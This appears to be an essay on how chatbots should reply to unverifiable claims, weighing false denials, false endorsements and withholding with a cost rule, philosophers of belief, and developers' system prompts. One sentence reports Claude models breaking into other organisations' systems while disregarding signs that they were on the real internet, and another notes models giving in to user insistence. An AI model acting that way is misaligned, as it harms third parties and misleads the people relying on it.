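4. Who would have to know if the claim were true, and what have they said?

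Tracing a report to its source comes first because copies are common. CJR's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines* found that search chatbots often cite syndicated or copied versions of articles, so a single report can look like several. Rewriting can also reverse the facts. Wired's article about its test opens with the raid in Venezuela as fact. Of two rewrites, msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) calls the events a "fictional crisis", and The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* calls them a "fabricated scenario". A chatbot checking whether the US captured Maduro could find both rewrites and conclude from two sites that it didn't.

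Counting the independent origins of a claim, rather than the pages that repeat it, can greatly change how likely the claim seems. Suppose a claim starts with a 1% chance of being true, and a report of it is ten times more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. Three independent reports raise the probability to about 91%, while thirty copies of one report raise it only to about 9%. The blog posts and preprints on bixonimania came from one team, and the journal article relied on the preprints, so these seemingly separate kinds of evidence shared one origin.

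Checking dates catches other errors. A page from December 2025 that names Maduro as president can be accurate but is not evidence of what happened on 3 January. The *Bixonimania* preprint cites two articles from 2023 with the disease's name in their titles, although the team seems to have first circulated the word in 2024.

A source in a position to know can outweigh many pages from sources that aren't. In June 2025, The Telegraph and other established outlets repeated a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran, and NewsGuard found that their stories flooded the search results. Cargolux, the airline whose flights were at issue, replied that its tracking data showed none of them entering Iranian airspace. An airline has a motive to deny this, so its word alone isn't decisive, but it has data that a newspaper repeating the story does not. For some subjects, an organization that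 would have to know keeps a complete list, and checking that list gives far stronger evidence than any search of the open web.

Chatbots can already do some of this. When NPR asked in its test how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no audited count to support them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, gets better answers by telling a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first reply. He has also seen a chatbot find the only existing debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

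A determined hoaxer can make articles appear to come from several sources and give them plausible dates, as the wristband's promoters presumably tried to do. A real product should also leave evidence outside the articles that is harder to fake, such as a manufacturer with an address or a customer who wears the wristband.

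## Deciding whether to deny, confirm or withhold

A model that doesn't recognise a regional film festival, and can't search for it, might put the chance that the festival is real at 46%, one of the figures worked out earlier. The best reply depends on both that probability and how much harm each mistake would do. A developer can compare replies by giving each mistake a rough score for harm.

### The cheapest reply

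Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true. Let *D* be the cost of a false denial, *C* the cost of a false endorsement and *w* the cost of withholding, and suppose that a correct confirmation or denial costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

- Denying: pD, because a denial does harm only if the claim is true.
- Confirming: (1 − p)C, because a confirmation does harm only if the claim is false.
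- Withholding: w, whether the claim is true or false.

Withholding is cheaper than denying when w < pD, or p > w/D. It is cheaper than confirming when w < (1 − p)C, or p < 1 − w/C. So withholding is the best reply when

**w/D < p < 1 − w/C**

The model should deny the claim when p is below this range and confirm it when p is above. The range exists only if w is less than CD/(C + D). If w is greater, the model should never withhold, and should confirm when p is above C/(C + D) and deny when p is below it.

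Engineers have used rules like this for decades in pattern recognition, where a machine sorts inputs such as scanned letters into classes. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for refusing to classify an input, an option researchers now call the *reject option*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version in which each error carries a penalty of 1 and each refusal a penalty of c. The machine refuses when p, the probability that the input belongs to a given class, is between c and 1 − c.

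The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the penalty for refusing must be smaller than the penalty for an error, or the machine would do better to answer every time. With two possible answers, it must be less than half the penalty for an error, because a machine that picks the more likely answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

Suppose D = 5, C = 10 and w = 1, so that a false endorsement is twice as bad as a false denial and having to check elsewhere is a minor nuisance. Withholding is then best when p is between 0.2 and 0.9. The table applies these values to three things the model doesn't recognise, using the probabilities from the earlier examples that started with even odds.

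| What the model doesn't recognise | p | Cost of denying | Cost of withholding | Cost of confirming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous thing from before the cutoff | 5% | **0.25** | 1 | 9.5 |
| An obscure thing from before the cutoff | 46% | 2.3 | **1** | 5.4 |
| A phone released after the cutoff | 50% | 2.5 | **1** | 5 |

The model should deny that the famous thing is real and withhold judgement on the other two.

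Whether the model should deny a claim depends heavily on the starting odds. If the obscure thing had a 10% chance of being real at first, the model's failure to recognise it would lower that chance to 9%. The model should then deny it, even though the failure provided almost no evidence. A model rarely knows the starting odds well.

The model doesn't need an exact figure, however. In this example, it only has to determine whether p is below 0.2, above 0.9 or somewhere between. A small mistake near a threshold does little harm. If the model estimates 15% and the true figure is 25%, denying has an expected loss of 1.25, compared with 1 for withholding. If the true figure is 60%, the expected loss from denying is 3. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability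 estimates contain large errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. For a chatbot, that would mean adjusting the thresholds for denying and confirming separately, according to how often each kind of reply turns out to be wrong.

### A drug, a fire and a quiz

The harm done by a false denial, a false confirmation or a withheld answer depends on the question. Suppose a patient asks about the dose of a medicine the model doesn't recognise. Wrongly denying that the medicine exists might persuade the patient to stop taking it, and inventing a dose might poison them. Withholding an answer would still do little harm, because the patient can ask a pharmacist.

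If someone asks whether there is a chemical fire near their home, a false denial could be fatal, while a false alarm would mostly waste an afternoon. Withholding an answer is also more harmful than usual because the person has to act quickly. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer is little worse than a blank.

| Question | D | C | w | Deny below | Confirm above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 5 | 10 | 1 | 20% | 90% |
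| Drug name | 50 | 100 | 1 | 2% | 99% |
| Breaking emergency | 100 | 10 | 3 | 3% | 70% |
| Trivia | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% |

If there is a 5% chance that the thing is real, the model should withhold in the drug and fire cases, although it would deny an ordinary claim with the same probability. In the quiz, it should always give the more likely answer. It would need a different policy if the quiz deducted marks for wrong answers, as some tests of language models do.

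All these costs are invented, and people could reasonably dispute them. For example, residents might learn to ignore the chatbot after repeated false alarms, which would raise C for emergencies.

False denials can be especially harmful when a model is acting on its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems, and found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

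The same arithmetic can show when a search is worthwhile. Take an ordinary claim with a 50% chance of being true, where withholding carries a loss of 1. Suppose a search would find a report 90% of the time if the claim were true, and something resembling a report 5% of the time if it were false. A report would raise the probability to about 95%, so the model would confirm. An empty result would lower it to about 10%, so the model would deny. The expected loss after searching is 0.5, compared with 1 for withholding, so the search is worthwhile if the delay and computing add a loss of less than 0.5.

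### Clifford's shipowner

These calculations treat some mistakes as acceptable if they are rare or minor enough. The English mathematician William Clifford took a stricter view in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He imagines a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs repairs, but talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks, and the owner collects the insurance.

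Clifford considers the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it. He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford's principle is that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

The cost rule is based on the claim's probability when the model replies, so, as Clifford also argued, a lucky outcome doesn't make a bad choice good. A model that denied a claim with a 46% chance of being true would have chosen badly, even if the claim turned out to be false.

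Clifford's second example is closer to what chatbots do. Agitators on an island publicly accuse members of a religious group of stealing children. A commission finds the accused innocent, and the agitators could easily have found the evidence if they had looked. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture had a similar fault, since reports of the capture were already online.

Clifford also considers a busy man who says he has no time to study the evidence. "Then he should have no time to believe," Clifford answers. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that skips searching for an event to save time shouldn't deny that the event happened.

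Clifford is this strict partly because he fears that society will lose the habit of testing claims. Someone who believes things carelessly encourages others to be careless about what they tell him. The worry seems to apply more strongly to a chatbot, which may give the same careless answer to thousands of people.

But Clifford says people often have a duty to act on probabilities before they have enough evidence for a belief, partly because acting can produce the missing evidence. A chatbot that puts the chance of a chemical fire at 30% can therefore tell the user to close the windows and check with the fire service, without confirming that there is a fire.

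Clifford doesn't say how much evidence is sufficient. Under the cost rule, the amount depends on what is at stake.

### James's reply

The American philosopher William James thought Clifford was too afraid of mistakes. In *The Will To Believe* (1897), he argues that "We must know the truth" and "we must avoid error" are separate commands. Someone who believes nothing makes no errors but also misses every truth. James compares Clifford's advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. He thinks people's feelings and temperament determine how much weight they give each aim, and he doesn't accept that Clifford's fear of being fooled should bind everyone else.

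James allows this only for what he calls genuine options. The choice must be *live*, meaning both possibilities seem credible to the person choosing; *forced*, meaning they can't avoid choosing; and *momentous*, meaning the stakes are high or the chance won't come again. It must also be a question that, by its nature, evidence can't settle. His main example is religious faith.

James recommends waiting for the evidence on ordinary questions of fact. He asks what difference it makes to most people whether they have a theory of X-rays. He and Clifford would therefore probably both advise a chatbot to withhold judgement about an obscure film festival until someone has checked.

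An emergency is closer to a forced choice, because a resident who waits for proof of a fire is in effect choosing to stay put. But evidence can settle whether there is a fire, so James's argument wouldn't directly justify believing that there is one. Clifford's point about acting on probabilities is more useful here.

### Levi and Pettigrew

Later philosophers, including Isaac Levi, turned James's two aims into formal rules. Levi's 1967 book *Gambling with Truth* treats accepting a belief as a bet that could bring new information but might introduce an error. Under his rule, as Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, a person lists *k* possible answers and chooses a level of boldness, *b*, between 0 and 1. They reject every answer whose probability is below *b/k* and believe only that one of the remaining answers is true.

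If the possible answers are "real" and "invented", a person with boldness b withholds judgement when the probability of "real" is between b/2 and 1 − b/2. For example, a boldness of 0.4 gives a range from 20% to 80%. At a boldness of 0 the person always withholds, and at 1 they accept whichever answer is even slightly more likely. Chow's rule gives the same range when c = b/2.

When there are more than two possible answers, Levi's rule can produce a partial conclusion. For the unrecognised earthquake in the earlier example, the chances were about 66% that it was invented, 33% that it was real and recent, and under 2% that it was real and older. With a boldness of 0.6, the rule eliminates any answer with a probability below 20%, which leaves the conclusion that the earthquake is either invented or recent. Any boldness from about 0.06 to 0.98 leads to the same conclusion. This is more useful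 than "I don't know" because it gives a reason to check recent news.

Levi also disagreed with the philosopher Richard Rudner about how to weigh errors when deciding what to believe. According to Seidenfeld, Levi argued that scientists can weigh errors by purely cognitive values, separate from economic, ethical or political ones. *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (Levi, 1962) tentatively concludes that accepting a hypothesis need not mean acting on it. On this view, the danger of giving the wrong dose should affect the model's reply to the patient, which has practical consequences, but not its estimate of how likely the drug is to exist.

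*Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew, 2021) presents a simpler version, building on work by Thomas Kelly, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Being right is worth R, being wrong loses W, and withholding is worth zero. It is rational to believe a claim when its probability is above W/(R + W), to disbelieve it below R/(R + W) and to withhold judgement in between. If R = 2 and W = 3, the thresholds are 60% for belief and 40% for disbelief. If W is no larger than R, there is no range for withholding.

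This matches the cost rule when false denials and false endorsements are equally bad. Compared with being right, withholding loses R, so w = R, and either error loses R + W.

Two people with the same evidence can therefore reasonably respond differently. Pettigrew gives the example of an urn with seven purple balls and three green ones. One person believes the next ball drawn will be purple, while another, who minds errors more, withholds judgement.

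Wolfgang Schwarz has doubts about this approach. In *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, he asks what a person's R and W are supposed to measure, and adds that rules based on a probability threshold have well-known problems. For example, suppose a model denies 100 unrelated claims, each with a 5% chance of being true. Its confidence in each denial is above the 80% normally required, but there is more than a 99% chance that at least one denial is wrong. The model could reasonably make each denial separately without being justified in asserting all of them together.

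A chatbot also has to consider other people's tolerance for error. Pettigrew imagines leading a friend, roped to him, through mist in the Scottish Highlands. He would happily risk going on to the summit, but he knows his friend would turn back. He thinks it would be wrong to choose the summit for both of them. He suspects cautious people's attitudes should count for more in such decisions, although one very cautious person shouldn't decide for a whole population. A chatbot usually doesn't know how much risk its user would accept, so when the stakes are high, it has a reason to withhold over a fairly wide range of probabilities.

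### Leaving the question open

Levi and Pettigrew both treat withholding as something a person can choose. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is an attitude, not just a lack of belief either way. Someone who has never heard of bixonimania neither believes nor disbelieves that it is real, but they haven't suspended judgement, because they have never considered the question. Friedman connects suspending judgement with inquiry, so on her view a person who suspends judgement still has the question open.

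To withhold judgement in Friedman's sense, a chatbot must treat the festival's existence as an open question and be ready to change its reply when evidence arrives. Replying "I can't help with that" is a failure to answer, which isn't enough to count as withholding judgement.

Levi saw suspended judgement as a way for people who disagree to investigate together. *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* (Olsson, 2006) explains that, in Levi's view, they can always go back to what they both accept and start from there. Each gives up some information by doing this, and Levi didn't claim it is always justified. In the *Seinfeld* conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 and the user disagreed only about which character took the lie-detector test, so they could have left that open and looked up the episode.

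Treating a question as settled can stop an inquiry too early. In an example Olsson takes from Levi, President George W. Bush and his advisers presumably had no doubt in the months before the invasion of Iraq that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, so they saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue. A chatbot that is sure an event didn't happen likewise has no reason to search for it, and a user who believes its denial may stop looking too.

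### A denial needs evidence too

A denial such as "There is no such festival" is a claim about the world, and it can be wrong just as a confirmation can. This is true whether disbelief is a separate attitude, as Pettigrew lists it, or belief that the claim is false, as Schwarz would rather treat it.

If a false denial does as much harm as a false confirmation, a model that confirms a claim only when it is at least 90% sure the claim is true should deny one only when it is at least 90% sure the claim is false. In the example with D = 5 and C = 10, the model can deny a claim when it is 80% sure the claim is false, because a false denial does half as much harm as a false confirmation. Anyone who wants a lower standard for denials has to argue that false denials do less harm than false confirmations, or that withholding does more harm when a claim is false than when it is true.

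A chatbot that denied a claim for lack of proof would be making a weak argument from ignorance. Even if the burden of proof lies with whoever says that something exists, that only excuses the chatbot from accepting the claim.

A model should not lower its standard for denials because of a better objection, that invented names vastly outnumber real ones because anyone can string words together. This affects how likely the festival is to exist, so it should already be part of p, and lowering the standard as well would count the same evidence twice. It is a good reason to expect a random string of words not to name a festival, but users mostly ask about names they have seen somewhere.

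The standard for denying a claim shouldn't be impossible to meet either. Olsson describes a warning by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce against "absolute denial of an unusual phenomenon", which Peirce thought could block further inquiry. Olsson finds this warning "not obviously correct". Taken as a strict rule, it would stop a chatbot from denying that a perpetual-motion machine works.

The argument also applies to a model that changes its answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, if being wrong matters more than being right, believing two claims that can't both be true is always worse than suspending judgement on both. Suppose a model confirms that a festival exists in one conversation and denies it in the next, with the same evidence. One answer is right and the other is wrong, so the model scores R − W in total,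 less than the zero it would get by withholding both times. A developer can test for this inconsistency by asking the same question repeatedly.

### Objections to withholding

Withholding can be evasive. A chatbot might say that it can't confirm an event only because the subject is controversial, even when a search has returned ten good reports. This is a mistake under the cost rule. If the event is 99% likely, withholding has ten times the expected cost of confirming, given the ordinary costs. A user who sees only the reply can't easily tell an honest "I can't confirm that" from an evasive one, which is one reason a chatbot should explain why it is withholding.

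Withholding can also make an absurd claim sound respectable. If someone asks whether vaccines contain tiny devices that control people, the answer "I can't verify that" suggests that the question is open. The evidence against this claim is overwhelming, so p is far below every threshold in the table and the model should deny it.

Pettigrew discusses an imaginary woman who believes a similar theory, which also holds that medical officials are part of the plot. The woman expects officials to say the vaccines are safe whether or not they are, so their assurances barely reduce her confidence in the theory. She destroys a clinic's vaccine supply, and two people die of COVID-19 as a result. Her reasoning depends on giving the theory a high probability before looking at any evidence, and a chatbot has no reason to do the same.

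A claim's absurdity isn't always a good guide to whether it's false. James would call the vaccine theory a "dead" hypothesis for anyone who can't take it seriously, but he points out that deadness depends on the person, not on the hypothesis itself. To a model trained before 2026, the capture of a sitting president might seem nearly as absurd. Before denying a claim, the model needs strong evidence against it, not just a sense that it is ridiculous.

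The objection does reveal a simplification in the cost rule, which assigns the same penalty to withholding whether the claim is true or false. When the claim is false, withholding also leaves the asker without a warning. Suppose that the penalty for withholding is 1 when the claim is true and 2 when it is false, with D = 5 and C = 10 as before. The model should then deny claims below about 33% instead of 20%, while the threshold for confirming falls only from 90% to 89%. The change affects doubtful claims, such as one with a 25% chance of being true, which the model should now deny instead of withholding. It should deny absurd claims under either set of penalties.

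A chatbot that withholds too often becomes useless. James argues that sceptics take risks like everyone else. He imagines a man who keeps putting off proposing to a woman because he can't be sure she will "prove an angel" as a wife. The man loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

Suppose users ask a chatbot about 100 claims, each with a 97% chance of being true. With the ordinary losses, withholding every time gives a total loss of 100, while confirming every claim gives an expected loss of 30, even though about three of the confirmations would be wrong. If the chatbot almost always replies that it can't confirm the claim, users will probably learn to ignore that reply, even when the medicine they ask about might not exist.

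## Wording the reply, and the rules developers have written

Users are less likely to ignore "I can't confirm that" if the chatbot explains why it can't and tells them what to do next. Anthropic covers such replies in its *system prompts*, the instructions it puts before every conversation in its Claude apps. OpenAI publishes a longer document, the Model Spec, that describes how it wants its models to behave.

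### Anthropic's rule on recent claims

Claude Fable 5.1's system prompt, dated 1 September 2026, gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff. In it, Anthropic writes that Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-Jun 2026 claims it can't verify without search". Claude should mention the cutoff only when it is relevant, and recommend a web search when its knowledge may be out of date.

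Governments use nearly the same phrase when they refuse to comment, so a model that recited it would sound as if it were hiding something. Anthropic's other instructions describe a more natural reply. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today, expecting to have missed some news. If someone asks who holds an office now, Claude names the last officeholder it knows of and adds that this may have changed. The instruction may only partly work, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that models can state the date they were given and still write as though it were earlier.

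Anthropic also has rules for the details that Claude supplies itself. If Claude has some basis for a web address, ID, figure, name or fact but can't verify it, it should say so when it states it. If it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know instead of guessing. It also shouldn't call someone by a name it has worked out from their email address, because "A name Claude supplies is a claim about who someone is". If a user mentions an attached file, Claude should check that there is one before answering.

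The confirm-or-deny rule covers only claims about events after the cutoff, so it doesn't apply to a small film festival that began in 2019. The rule on unverified facts could fill this gap, since "there is no such festival" is also a statement Claude can't verify, but Anthropic seems to have written that rule with invented details in mind. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 dated 9 November 2026 has a wider gap because it contains the same confirm-or-deny rule, with a cutoff at the end of May, but not the sentences about web addresses, figures and names.

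Opus 5 has a stricter rule for doses of over-the-counter medicine when the user says the medicine is for a child. Anthropic tells the model to find the product's label online and report the dose printed there. If it can't, it should give no number from memory and refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. This fits the cost rule in the previous section, especially because the parent probably has the label at hand.

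### The export-control notice

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Opus 5 could not have learned any of this in training, so Anthropic describes the events in the model's system prompt, tells it to confirm them if asked, and adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison (2026) quoted the notice on 9 August and commented that it keeps Claude from giving wrong answers about the export controls.

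The general rule should already have prevented a denial. But with that rule alone, Opus 5 would have replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the suspension. A user who had just lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks might well take that as evasion, since the company involved makes Claude. The story also sounds like a rumour, because governments don't usually force a company to withdraw a product days after its launch, so a model might dismiss it despite a general instruction not to.

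Along with the facts, Anthropic tells Opus 5 that its only information about the events comes from this notice, links to a company statement, and warns that things may have changed since. The model can therefore give the user a source and some idea of the notice's age. The source is Anthropic's own account of its dealings with the government, so a user who wants an independent one has to look for news reports.

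Fable 5.1's prompt contains no such notice, perhaps because its cutoff falls after the suspension. But Anthropic restored access to the models on 1 July, a day after that cutoff, and training data often includes little about the last weeks before a cutoff. Fable 5.1's training data might therefore cover the suspension but not the restoration.

Anthropic can write notices for a few events that many users will ask about, but not for every election, recall and bankruptcy. It also has to keep the notices up to date. On 30 October, the Opus 5 prompt listed Fable 5.1 among Anthropic's newest models, and by 9 November the company had replaced it with Fable 5.2.

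Notices can also prevent false endorsements. In both prompts, Anthropic tells Claude that a well-known American eating disorder helpline has closed permanently and names another to recommend instead. The old number probably appears many times in the training text, so a model that relied on familiarity would keep giving it out.

System prompts have combined a general rule with particular facts since at least May 2025. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4 from that month, Anthropic told Claude neither to agree with nor to deny claims about events after January 2025, and separately stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election.

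### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI published its latest Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the document is now organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

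An earlier revision, from August, is more relevant to unverified claims. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe it as adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarifying how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", a phrase that also covers premises that are unsupported but not false.

The 2025 editions ranked the possible responses to a question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Giving no answer is in the middle, as it is under the cost rule, but the ranking doesn't show how much worse each response is than the one before it, so a model can't use it to decide when to withhold an answer. OpenAI (2025) also listed wrong medication dosages among the errors that a model can make less harmful by expressing uncertainty.

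OpenAI treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this makes a change of factual stance visible to everyone, because users have to ask for it openly. The October edition keeps this principle for points of view. A user can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that the user would like to hear it. On the day OpenAI published that edition, it also updated the free version of GPT-6 to make it less flattering, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

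The new edition also has rules about memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and shouldn't claim to have saved or deleted something unless it knows it did. The first rule is also useful for unverified claims, because "You told me the festival is in May" is true even if the festival doesn't exist.

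*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. On recent events, though, Anthropic's system prompts contain the more specific rule. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which unverified claims often are. An example in which the model corrects someone who thinks the Earth is flat would do little to help it respond to a claim about a festival it doesn't recognise.

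Models may not always follow the rules their developers write. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind it and can never cover every situation. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution, even though Anthropic uses it in training.

*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert et al., 2026) reports that other developers have also begun to publish such documents. They don't all treat the cutoff in the same way. xAI told its Grok 3 chatbot, in instructions published in 2025, that its knowledge was continuously updated and had no strict cutoff. This was partly true, because Grok could search the web, but a model that took it literally would treat its failure to recognise this morning's news as evidence that the news was false.

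### Four replies to one question

Suppose a traveller writes to a chatbot that can't search the web: "Corvane Air went bust this morning. How do I get my money back for Friday's flight?" The airline is invented, but assume that the model's training text, which ends in June, describes it as a real company.

| Kind of reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| False denial | Corvane Air has not gone bust. You may have seen a false rumour. The airline is operating normally and your flight on Friday will go ahead. |
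| False endorsement | I'm sorry to hear that. Corvane Air collapsed this morning after months of heavy losses. Send your claim to the administrators within 14 days to get a full refund. |
| Empty hedge | I can't verify that information. Situations like this can change quickly and many factors may apply. Please consult official sources. |
| Good answer | I can't look up today's news and my information ends in June, so I wouldn't know if Corvane failed this morning. Check its website and the aviation regulator's before you cancel anything. If it has stopped flying, ask your card company about a refund first. If you booked a package, contact the company that sold it, which may owe you a refund or another flight. Which country did you book in, and how did you pay? |

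The labels on the first two replies assume the worst case for each. If Corvane is still flying, the first reply is right about the bankruptcy, though the model could not have known that Friday's flight would go ahead. If Corvane has failed, the traveller may go to the airport on Friday for nothing and lose four days in which they could have claimed.

If Corvane has failed, the second reply is right about the main point, but the model has invented the losses and the 14-day limit. If Corvane hasn't failed, the traveller might cancel a valid ticket and lose the fare.

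The third reply is true whether or not the airline has failed, but it doesn't help the traveller, because it neither names official sources to check nor explains why the model can't verify the claim. The fourth recommends steps that are useful in either case.

### The parts of a good answer

A good answer begins with what the model can't do, then explains how strongly its ignorance counts against the claim, which depends on the claim. For a regional festival, the model might write that it doesn't recognise the name but wouldn't recognise most small festivals. If someone asks about a war between France and Spain in 2015, it should answer that there wasn't one, and add that it would certainly have come across reports of it. Giving the reason also lets the user correct it. For example, a user who knows that the festival draws 200,000 people a year can see that the model was wrong to treat it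 as small.

What the model knew before its cutoff may be worth mentioning, but where it appears in the reply matters. Though true, "Corvane was still flying in June" sounds like a rebuttal when given as the answer to a claim about this morning. Perplexity's reply that Maduro was president "as of late 2025" had the same problem.

The practical help comes next, and it has to stay conditional. In the sample answer, the advice about card companies applies to any airline that stops flying, so the model can give it without knowing anything about Corvane's finances. For the Melbourne film festival, the model could explain how short film festivals usually take submissions, but it shouldn't add a deadline or a fee, or describe the festival's history, even if the first sentence of the reply includes an "if".

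A good answer also names a specific source that would know, rather than vague "official sources". If the question is whether an airline has lost its licence, that source is the aviation regulator. The answer can still be short. In both prompts, Anthropic asks for brief caveats and for most of the reply to go to the main answer, and one of the sample's five sentences covers the model's limits.

A model that can act on a claim may have to stop and ask before it does. KIberblick gives an example from the Model Spec of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if the payee's bank details have changed. Likewise, an agent managing the traveller's bookings should not cancel Friday's flight because of one unverified message.

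### How readers take a hedge

Experiments suggest that people respond to expressions of uncertainty and that small differences in wording matter. For the 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

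For unverified claims, the personal wording is also more accurate. "I can't check whether Corvane has gone bust" is true even if the regulator posted the answer on its website hours ago, whereas "It's unclear whether Corvane has gone bust" would then be false, because it describes the evidence in the world rather than what the model can check.

A long explanation can weaken a hedge. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compared how accurate models were with how accurate people thought they were. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people got better at judging how accurate the answers were.

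These participants read answers to factual questions, some of which were hedged, and they weren't asked to accept that something existed. Still, the result on length suggests a risk in giving conditional help. Four paragraphs on how to claim against Corvane's administrators could persuade a reader that there are administrators, even if the opening sentence is conditional. Repeating the "if" where the advice begins, as the sample answer does, is an easy precaution.

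### Acknowledging a belief without endorsing it

A chatbot can acknowledge that someone believes something without taking a position on whether it's true. This has been surprisingly hard for models. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 of them in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). In one task, a user states a belief and then asks the model whether the user believes it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false.

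GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models seem to have corrected the false belief when the question was only whether the person held it. The newer models were right 95% of the time about a third person's false beliefs, compared with 62.6% about the user's own.

These models are old now, and few people ask a chatbot to tell them what they believe, but the underlying mistake is more common. ChatGPT made a similar one in January when it told people who asked about Maduro that they had probably confused real events with misinformation. It could have said that they had evidently read about a capture, and that it had no information about one.

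Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules for a related case, users who show signs of delusion or mania. Anthropic tells Claude that it can validate their emotions "without validating false beliefs". In October 2025, OpenAI added similar guidance to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. This rule only partly applies to ordinary conversation, because it assumes that the belief is known to be false. The traveller's worry about losing money makes sense whether or not Corvane has failed, and the model can respond to it without treating the bankruptcy as a fact or a delusion. Anthropic also limits its rule in the same passage, telling Claude not to treat reasonable disagreement as a loss of contact with reality.

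### When to change the answer

Suppose the traveller replies, "It HAS gone bust, I'm telling you." Models often gave in to this sort of insistence in the earlier nudging experiments, but it should barely change their estimate. Say the model puts the chance of a bankruptcy at 50%. Perhaps 90% of travellers who are right would insist when doubted, and perhaps 80% of those who are mistaken would too. Insistence then raises the probability only to about 53%, because mistaken travellers insist nearly as often.

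Now suppose the traveller pastes a notice from the aviation regulator, with today's date and a reference number. If the traveller is 50 times more likely to do this when the airline has failed than when it hasn't, the probability rises to about 98%, and the model should stop withholding. A detail about how the traveller knows, such as "I'm at the airport and the check-in desks are closed", could also count for a lot, because it is new evidence even though it comes from the same person.

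Pasted text can be fake, and Anthropic warns Claude that users can add text made to look as if it came from Anthropic. The model can deal with most of this risk by attributing the claim, as in "according to the notice you pasted", and by considering whether the user has anything to gain from a forgery. A traveller gains nothing by lying to a chatbot about an airline's bankruptcy, but someone who wants song lyrics has a motive to misstate the song's age, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to reproduce only lyrics first published before 1929. Anthropic therefore tells the model to rely on what it knows of the date instead of the user's word, and to decline if it isn't sure.

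A user can get help without convincing the model that a company has gone bust, by writing "Assume it has gone bust and help me claim." The model can follow that explicit instruction without confirming that the company has failed.

The 2025 editions of the Model Spec allowed a model to acknowledge a user's opinion, or empathise with the reasons for it, but not to change its position solely to agree. The same rule should apply when a user presses for a denial. A user who asks three times whether the Corvane story is "obviously fake" has supplied no more evidence than one who insists that it's true.

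Holding firm is only right if the model has checked its grounds. In the *Seinfeld* conversation, Claude Opus 4.8, not the user, had the false memory, and the user's objection was a good reason to reconsider. Anthropic asks Claude to own its mistakes and keep working on the problem, without excessive apology or "surrender". After an objection, the model can review why it gave its answer and search if it's able to. If it finds it was relying only on a vague memory, it should withdraw the denial, even if the user has offered no proof.

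## Citations and documents

A reference to a paper or a court case is easier to check than most claims, because it gives a title, an author and a place of publication that anyone can look up. Chatbots have still given lawyers and researchers many references to papers and cases that don't exist. Programs built to catch them often make the opposite mistake and flag real references as fake.

### Mata v. Avianca

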